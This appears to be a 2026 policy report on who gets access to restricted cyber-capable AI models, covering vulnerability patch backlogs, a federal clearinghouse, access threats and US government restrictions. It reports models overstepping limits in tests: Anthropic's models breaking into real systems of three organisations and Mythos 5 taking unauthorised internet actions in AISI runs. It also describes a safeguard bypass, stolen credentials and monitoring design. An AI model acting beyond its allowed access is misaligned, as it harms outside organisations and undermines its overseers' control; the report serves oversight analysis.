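After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it and write a report, and the maintainer has to understand the problem, write a fix and test it. People still do much of this work.

Defenders can lose much of their head start if maintainers fix flaws too slowly. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws, maintainers fix 200 a week, and rivals are 26 weeks behind. When the rivals catch up, maintainers will have fixed 5,200 flaws, leaving 4,800 open. To finish in time, they would have to fix about 385 a week. Finding another 10,000 flaws would only add to the backlog.

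The measured rate is much lower than 200. The dashboard Anthropic publishes showed 532 more patches on 2 November than on 22 May, an increase of about 23 a week. Reports grew by about 149 a week, so six to seven new reports arrived for every flaw maintainers fixed.

A total of 4,458 reports were still open by November. The table applies the measured rate to Anthropic's June forecast that rivals would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It assumes Anthropic sends no new reports.

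| | Open at the start | Fixes a week | Weeks left | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10,000 | 200 | 26 | 4,800 |
| Glasswing, if rivals catch up in December 2026 | 4,458 | 23 | 4 | About 4,400 |
| Glasswing, if rivals catch up in June 2027 | 4,458 | 23 | 30 | About 3,800 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of the open ones are wrong. But even if half of those open in June were false or too trivial to fix, about 1,500 would remain.

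In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were less than 90 days old, the time it normally allows before publishing a flaw; it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without an announcement; and maintainers already had too much to do. The first reason no longer explains much. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and when their 90 days had passed, it knew of 421 patches in total. Even if every patch was for one of those reports, about three quarters of them had no known patch, although some of these were probably duplicates or mistakes.

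Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the open-source rate. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. If that is right, more repair staff would help open-source projects more than a better model would.

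### The burden on volunteers

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. They were already receiving many poor reports that other people had written with AI, and they have to read every report to tell whether it is useful.

Bad reports can create a lot of work for maintainers, as happened with curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos that were described as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. By November Anthropic had sent him 45 more reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 of these, rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. Curl is only one project, but its results suggest that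 the firms' 94.2% is a poor guide to what a maintainer will get from the unreviewed findings.

Anthropic has partly moved the checking to maintainers. Its free scanning service, launched in October, lets them request a scan of their project and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Sharing unchecked results gets information to willing maintainers sooner, and someone who knows the code may spot a false alarm faster than an outside firm. It doesn't help a project whose only maintainer has no free time. Because of the volume of reports from all sources, Curl now accepts those of low or medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

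Sending maintainers fewer but better reports may work better than sending many. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that checks every finding and supplies evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The service may have chosen responsive projects or easy flaws, which would raise its fix rate, but the difference is large.

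Money would also help if it paid for maintainers' time. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Divided among the 5,087 reports, that would be about $6,900 per report, enough to pay a skilled programmer for a few days' work on each.

### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects only those who install it. In July 2026 WordPress, the software behind many of the world's websites, released an automatic update to fix a serious flaw. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had found the flaw, wrote that many sites updated immediately but that millions stayed vulnerable. Updating can be much slower where it takes more effort. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the financial analysis firm Moody's found in October that even vulnerabilities attackers are already using typically take three months to patch.

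Some fixes are never released in an update. Open-source developers usually repair a flaw first in the newest working copy of their code, then have to copy the repair into each version that people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that never copied the repair. Because the repair is public, anyone can compare the two copies and learn about a flaw that still exists in the released software. Doing this on a large scale used to be very hard and is now very easy.

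A six-month head start therefore leaves less than six months for finding flaws. If organisations need three months to install a patch, maintainers have to release it within the first three months. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, which is well within that period. But that average can include only flaws that have already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

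### How long will attackers be behind?

Attackers already have some of these abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Defenders' head start therefore applies mainly to finding harder flaws and turning flaws into working attacks.

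The earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, December 2026, has arrived. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a developer six months behind would have models about 41% as capable by that measure, and a developer twelve months behind would have models about 17% as capable. Even a six-month gap could matter a great deal to a defender facing a long, complicated attack.

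The forecast was about AI companies in general, but open-weight models matter most for the third premise because their safeguards are easy to remove. How far they now trail on cyber tasks is unclear. General programming scores can't settle this, because a model may write good code and still be poor at carrying out a long attack. The best evidence would come from testing the leading open-weight models on the same simulated networks that AISI used for Mythos Preview. Until someone publishes that comparison, defenders would be safer planning for the short end of Anthropic's range.

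Attackers could also catch up by stealing the restricted model or an approved user's account. That risk rises with the number of users, and Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Even without the model, a leaked description of an unfixed flaw would give attackers a start, and Anthropic, its reviewers and hundreds of open-source projects now hold thousands of these descriptions.

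### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, became public. Together they let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026), AI had helped researchers expose the flaws and turn them into working attacks.

PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October, but word had already leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the company's decoy servers, which exist only to record attacks, received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Popular AI reports that website operators around the world took their services offline as a precaution.

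Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws increased soon after the patch came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws, though not on a mass scale. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

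The case gives the first premise some support. The flaws had survived for years, and AI helped researchers learn how to exploit them before any known mass attack. If attackers had learned this first, they might have used the flaws quietly for months. AI also helped defenders test the repairs.

The PHP case is much less encouraging about the rest of the argument. Defenders lost their lead at least four days before a patch was available, though nobody had stolen a model. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said frontier models had made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack. The same ability was useful to anyone who heard the rumours. Many servers also still run outdated versions of PHP. The flaws go back to version 5.4, but OffSeq lists no fix for versions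 older than 7.4.

Ferreira (2026) writes in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, so finding it was also not the main obstacle. The bug may have seemed too hard to exploit to be urgent. If so, the models' real contribution was to show that it was dangerous. An early-access program could use this ability by checking old, neglected bug reports as well as looking for new flaws.

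How much the case supports restricted access depends on which versions of the models the researchers used. If they had special versions, the restrictions may have kept others from finding the flaws sooner. If they used the public ones, attackers could have done the same work, and restricting stronger models would not have stopped them.

### The federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 is aimed at the work that follows the discovery of software flaws. The text printed in the Federal Register directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent several organisations from scanning the same code, confirm the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate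 repairs and patch distribution.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun taking in vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it and that officials plan to use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build a platform that receives reports from outsiders. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a tool that helps spot duplicate reports and supports validation (Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

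Removing duplicates should help maintainers, because several companies are now searching the same popular projects with similar models. A shared ranking could also help maintainers with little time decide which flaw to fix first. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) found experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but saw value in this kind of prioritising.

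Gold Eagle helps less with the slowest stages. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything. Section 2(d) doesn't provide pay for volunteers to write patches, and using Mythos to find more flaws could add to their backlog. The clearinghouse would do more good if it sent a tested patch with each report, or engineers to help write one.

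The clearinghouse also gathers unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target for spies. At the launch, officials had not said how they would protect sensitive data. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse but could use some of these flaws itself, so it has the same conflict of interest as it does in testing models.

Companies may also hesitate to report flaws because they fear legal consequences. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by telling Gold Eagle about a vulnerability. If the bank then needs three months to repair the flaw, its report is a record that it knew about the flaw during that time. The Treasury could reduce this worry by keeping reports from bank supervisors for a fixed period, as long as the bank is making progress on the repair. Only Congress could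 give firm protection against private lawsuits.

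## How can each kind of access be misused, and which controls fit?

Anyone with special access to a model could steal it, leak what they learn about it or use it to harm someone. Most publicly known failures, however, began with ordinary lapses, such as an exposed key, a badly configured test or a contractor's login. Stricter vetting of recipients would have prevented few of these, so controls on what people can do once they have access matter at least as much as vetting.

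### The threats in RUSI's report

Hurel and colleagues listed the dangers of evaluator access in May 2026. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the work. The report covers closed models only, and it excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement. It names seven threats:

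- **Model theft.** Someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction.** Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation.** Someone alters the model itself, so that it behaves in ways the developer did not intend.
- **Safeguard bypass.** Someone gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without altering the model.
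- **Accidental exposure.** A person or a system reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- **Credential compromise.** Someone gets hold of a legitimate user's password, key or account and uses it.
- **Access persistence.** Access stays open after the authorised period ends, and someone takes advantage of it.

The report treats an eighth entry, weaponisation, as the outcome of the others. Weaponisation means using the model's abilities to cause real-world harm, whether or not the user got access legitimately.

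The main difference between bypass and manipulation is that a bypass ends with the session, while a manipulated model stays altered for everyone who uses it afterwards. If the developer gives an evaluator a separate copy to experiment on, only that copy changes.

Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own, but focus on threats that involve people. Events in the summer of 2026 made that gap more important than it probably seemed in May.

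### Two rows of the Access–Risk Matrix

The report's Access–Risk Matrix lists eight types of access and rates how much each contributes to each threat. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. Access rated medium helps noticeably, and access rated low helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, draw on published research, reported incidents and the experts' views. They don't measure how likely an attack is.

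Here are the ratings for querying a model and for changing its internals:

| Threat | Querying the model | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Safeguard bypass | High | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |
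| Weaponisation | Medium | High |

Querying is rated high risk only for safeguard bypass, because anyone who can send prompts can look for ones that the safeguards miss. Theft is a medium risk because a competitor could collect enough answers to train an imitation. An account that nobody closes is also a medium risk, since its user can keep extracting information little by little. Manipulation doesn't apply, because prompts don't change the weights.

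Someone who can change the model's internals can remove the safeguards instead of getting around them, and can plant a behaviour that later users won't notice. These two abilities account for most of the high ratings. Persistence also rises to high, because someone whose access was never revoked by oversight could keep altering the model. Theft stays at medium because reading the weights is a separate type of access in the matrix, and is rated high for theft there.

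The second row covers both fine-tuning through a developer's interface (AL2) and full control over the weights (AL3). Fine-tuning through an interface is much easier to contain, so a developer shouldn't refuse it because of ratings that mainly reflect full control over the weights.

The matrix has no row for reduced-safeguard models, which is a bigger problem for defenders. Someone who steals a login to Mythos can only query the model, but the model will do dangerous work that the public version refuses. Such a model has few safeguards left to bypass, so a medium rating for weaponisation looks too low. METR (2026) handles this better in its own security rules. It puts keys to models without safeguards in the same category as keys to unreleased models, and guards both more closely than keys to public models.

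### Evaluators: stolen keys, leaked findings and shared knowledge

The best-known leak of a restricted model came from a research programme. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a new language model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure because Meta hadn't meant to publish the model and had protected it poorly. But the case is also close to theft, because someone posted the file.

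Approving each recipient helps less as the number of copies grows. If each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten recipients and 92% with 500. Evaluators who need access to the model's internals can instead run their tests on a copy they can't download, as Casper and colleagues suggested.

METR's two security incidents in 2026 involved much less sensitive access. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer when a bug silently switched off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

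METR was slow to notice the theft because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so it received no bill, and the key had no spending limit. If the thief used the credits at an even rate, an alert at the end of the second day would have kept the loss below $60,000.

The theft did little other damage because the researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models. This is the principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their work requires. A key that expired every week might not have helped, since the attacker had also set up a way back into the machine and could have taken the next key.

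In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords.

During the same period, METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data into a database behind a public website, where a bug could have let visitors read it. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR paid a reward for the report. The hackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

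Both incidents began on the evaluator's side, which exposes a weakness in RUSI's recommendations. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control they list, such as hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. But a developer can't protect a machine it doesn't know an evaluator is using. Their proposal that evaluators pass a security assessment before getting access would help more in such cases.

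Passing such an assessment could be expensive. METR has since hired a security lead, plans to hire a full-time security engineer and buys more help from a consultancy. Two security employees would be a noticeable share of its staff of about 35, and a university group of five could hardly afford one. Developers could reduce the cost for small groups by letting them work on the developers' own secure systems.

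Evaluators can also carry knowledge between competitors. In early 2026, METR had access to the internal models of four rival developers at once. METR (2026) described in February how it keeps these projects separate. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff also practise answering awkward questions because, for example, saying they don't have access to one model can reveal which others they do have.

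These rules protect well against careless talk but are less effective against what a researcher remembers. Someone who has seen one company's training methods will still know them when starting work at another. Separate teams for each developer would help, but a small evaluator may not have enough specialists to form them.

An evaluator's technical mistakes can also affect more than one company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a similar break-in by one of its own models, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

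The models had a trusted tester's access, with the usual cyber safeguards off, and went after the wrong targets, though nobody at Irregular or the developers had tried to attack anyone. Most of RUSI's controls are designed for threats from people, so they would not have helped much. Checking the test network's connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would probably have helped.

### Defenders: hijacked accounts and attackers who pass vetting

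Criminals already steal access to ordinary models for profit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that victims in finance, retail, technology and transport have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. An account with fewer safeguards would presumably be worth more to a thief.

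The clearest report of unauthorised use of a restricted cyber model concerns Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that a small group in a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, but still had access about two weeks later.

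Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. According to VKTR, it had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group bypassed Glasswing's vetting by coming in through a contractor. A developer that screens its customers carefully therefore has to be just as careful with its suppliers, and be able to detect users it hasn't approved.

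There is no comparable public case of an attacker applying as a defender and passing the checks. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a developer that caught such an attacker might prefer not to announce it.

### Governments: leaks, insiders and use beyond assessment

RUSI's report doesn't cover governments, but several of the threats it describes apply to them. If a government holds a copy of the weights, an official or a foreign intelligence service could steal it. An insider can still leak findings if the model stays on the developer's servers, and an attacker could learn from them what the model does best.

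There is no public case of a government leaking a frontier model. The closest precedent is from 2016 and 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools apparently taken from the NSA. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, used one of them. A stolen model could do more lasting damage than a stolen tool, because software makers can patch the flaw that a tool exploits, but attackers can use a model to look for new ones.

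A government can also misuse access without leaking anything. An agency that gets a model for 30 days of testing might keep using it for its own operations. The NSA might be especially tempted, because it both tests models and runs operations. This would count as what RUSI calls access persistence, although Hurel and colleagues had spies, criminals and compromised evaluators in mind. Deleting the agency's copy or closing its accounts when the test ends would prevent this, provided someone outside the agency could check that it was done.

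In the best-documented failure by a government tester, AISI had no system for monitoring its tests as they ran. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models began taking unauthorised actions on the internet on 25 July 2026, but AISI didn't discover them until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped everything within an hour of that alert.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and models took unauthorised action in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one in 35. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called Mythos 5's behaviour severe. Some of the tasks contained errors that made Mythos 5 think it couldn't succeed within the rules, so the rate may be lower in a properly designed test.

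No official had abused the access, and AISI had deliberately let the models use the internet, so better vetting of its staff would have made no difference.

### Which controls fit which group?

The same five controls can help with all three groups, but they need different settings.

| | Governments | Evaluators | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Leaks, insiders, use beyond assessment | Stolen credentials, leaked findings, knowledge carried between companies | Attackers who pass vetting, hijacked accounts |
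| Least privilege | Accounts for the assessment team only | One model, and only the parts the test requires | Only the tasks and systems the user is responsible for |
| Time limits | Access and copies end with the assessment | Access ends with the evaluation | Renewable access with regular checks |
| Secure rooms | For weights and classified tests | For internals and training records | Rarely practical |
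| Logging | Records that an inspector outside the team can check | Amount of use visible to the developer, full records with the evaluator | Detailed records, with strict limits on who can read them |
| Monitoring | Watches the test and its network | Watches for unusual use of keys | Flags suspicious requests, usually without blocking them |

Time limits suit evaluators best, because an evaluation has an end. Anthropic gave METR wide-ranging access to investigate the break-ins from the Irregular environment for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend by agreement. Defenders, such as a hospital's security team, do ongoing work, so a developer can instead make their access lapse every few months unless the organisation confirms who still needs it. This also ends access for people who have changed jobs.

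Secure rooms let people work with sensitive material but not take it away. They help most when the danger is that someone will copy material such as model weights or training records. Secure rooms would badly slow down cyber defenders, because they have to connect the model to the code and networks it is meant to protect.

For defenders, the difficult choice is what to do about a suspicious request. Anthropic explains its answer in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Classifiers watched for three kinds of request:

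- **Prohibited use**, such as making a computer worm, for which Anthropic expects legitimate reasons to be very rare.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which has some legitimate uses but could do significant harm.
- **Dual use**, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is often legitimate.

For Glasswing partners, the classifiers flagged these requests but did not block them. In models for the general public, Anthropic planned to block all prohibited use and most high-risk dual use.

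Blocking flagged requests can interrupt far more legitimate work than misuse. Suppose 2,000 defenders each send 100 requests a day, and the classifiers flag 5% of them because ordinary security work looks dangerous. That makes 10,000 flags a day. If an attacker among the defenders triggers another 50, only about one flag in 200 comes from the attacker, and blocking would interrupt legitimate work 10,000 times a day to stop those 50 requests.

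Nobody can read 10,000 flags a day carefully either, so a reviewer would do better to compare accounts. The average defender triggers five flags and the attacker triggers 50, so the attacker's account stands out. Some penetration testers may also trigger 50, but a reviewer can ask a few dozen people what they are working on.

The drawback of this approach is that an attacker gets answers until someone acts, and a developer can't take back an exploit that the model has already written. The approach makes most sense for the second and third kinds of request. The case for letting even vetted partners make prohibited requests is weaker. If legitimate reasons for those requests are as rare as Anthropic expects, blocking them would hinder defenders very little, as long as the classifier rarely mistakes other work for prohibited requests.

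### What logs give away

Detailed logs are the main way to catch a defender who passed vetting and then attacked someone. To tell an attack from an authorised test, a reviewer usually has to see what the user asked for and which system it concerned. These logs may also describe flaws that the user's employer or client has not fixed yet.

Suppose a security firm uses a model to test a hospital's network, and the model finds a way into the patient records. The developer's log then contains the hospital's name, the flaw and perhaps a working exploit. If the hospital takes three months to install a fix and the developer keeps the log for 30 days, the flaw will be open the whole time the log exists. An intruder who reached the developer's logs could get similar information about many clients.

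Thirty days is a realistic retention period, since Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data that long, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The records from some tests would be far more sensitive than a hospital's. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* notes that it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit the vulnerabilities Mythos found, but a foreign intelligence service would certainly want a list of them.

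Evaluators object to logging for a different reason: a developer could use the records to prepare its model for their tests. But a developer that keeps no logs, as the European Commission can require during an official evaluation, can't detect someone using a key stolen from the evaluator.

Developers can often detect a hijacked account without reading its contents, by checking how much it uses the model, when and from where. A spending alert that recorded no prompts could have revealed the theft of METR's key, if METR had set the threshold above the cost of normal evaluations. For evaluators, the developer could therefore keep only this usage data, while the evaluator keeps the full record and shows it to an agreed third party if something goes wrong.

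An outline is less useful against a dishonest defender, because their pattern of use may look normal. A developer could scan each request automatically and keep the full text only when a classifier flags it. That would greatly reduce stored data, but the flagged requests are the most likely to describe a serious unfixed flaw.

The developer could encrypt those records with a key that the client holds. Reviewers would then need the client's consent to read them, and the developer could suspend a client that refused. This protects honest clients from break-ins at the developer and from curious employees there. It works badly if the client is the attacker, because suspension stops further misuse but leaves investigators without evidence. For the most dangerous models, a developer may have to keep its own key and require two people to approve each use of it.

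Deleting logs early can also destroy evidence of a break-in. Anthropic's earliest break-in from the Irregular environment happened in April, but the company discovered it only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs. A 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Those were Anthropic's own tests, so keeping the records didn't put a client's secrets at risk. For defenders' requests, a developer could delete the text after a few weeks but keep an outline for a year, so that it could still identify which accounts to investigate when a victim comes forward.

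## Who should decide which defenders and countries are let in or cut off?

Developers themselves chose the first cyber defenders to get access, but in June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit another to approved customers. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, and neither produced a public rule for future cases. Defenders outside the United States had no say in either decision.

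### The government as assessor, selector and customer

Executive Order 14409 connects government access with defender access in two places. Section 3(b)(iii), as the Federal Register prints it, lets developers work with the government to select the trusted partners that get covered models early. Section 2(c)(iii) directs CISA to help a wider group get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". That group includes government bodies at every level, rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure.

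Section 2(c)(iii) could help defenders whom developers tend to overlook, such as small hospitals that had little chance of getting into Project Glasswing. But the section provides no money and doesn't oblige developers to supply anyone. CISA's guidance was also due by 2 July, a month before officials had to finish the process for deciding which models are covered.

Under the order, the government assesses a model, helps choose who gets it next, and can be a recipient itself. Combining these jobs has practical benefits, since officials who have just watched a model break into a certain kind of industrial controller know which power companies need it most. The drawback is that the selection process applies only to covered models, so officials gain a say over a model's distribution by finding it dangerous enough to be covered. PBS quotes Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute,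 who thought the order was a step in the right direction but feared that officials could "weaponize" it against a company they were clashing with, such as Anthropic.

The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and gives rejected applicants no appeal. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that officials may ask partners for sensitive information and continuing cooperation in return.

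This arrangement gives independent evaluators no defined role. Officials may share assessments with "researchers" and could choose an evaluator as a trusted partner, but the stated purposes of early access are secure innovation and stronger defences. An evaluator therefore still depends on the developer for access, and its findings have no formal weight when the government decides who gets the model.

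### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Hurel's commentary for RUSI, the stated reason was concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

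The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders.

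The government didn't publish the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a ban on every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

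The government probably based the ban on nationality because it used export law, which mainly restricts foreigners. Nationality is a poor way to identify attackers. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 applicants to a defender programme were malicious. If half of all applicants and 90 of the malicious ones were foreign, excluding foreigners would stop 90 attackers and turn away 4,910 honest defenders. The imperfect check in that example stopped 95 attackers and turned away 990 defenders.

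As worded, the directive also covered curl's Swedish lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and British staff at AISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

On 14 June Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led a protest letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, and SecurityWeek later reported more than 100. The signatories conceded that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that other models were too and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers.

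The government also had supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly. There was a reasonable case for caution, because Fable and Mythos are the same model and only safeguards kept its hacking abilities from the public. An official who heard of a bypass in the first week couldn't be sure it was the only one.

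The bypass revealed little, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the dispute and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers gave it little reason to treat Fable as uniquely dangerous.

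The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

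In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing and research and staff for joint projects.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

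The second case began before the first had ended. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

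OpenAI complied the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* adds that OpenAI executives couldn't share how the White House approved the names. A company the White House turned down would therefore have had trouble learning why.

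OpenAI didn't think GPT‑5.6 Sol had reached the highest level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. In tests described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found bugs in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some components of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working one. OpenAI accepted the limit on access as the quickest route to a wider release. It objected to making such limits normal, because they kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. Sacks, who had called Anthropic reckless two weeks earlier, also warned against restricting access to American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

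CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. When Axios reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted".

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control order | Request from two White House offices |
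| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who lost access | Foreign nationals under the order, everyone in practice | Everyone except the approved partners |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June, Fable back on 1 July | Public release on 9 July |

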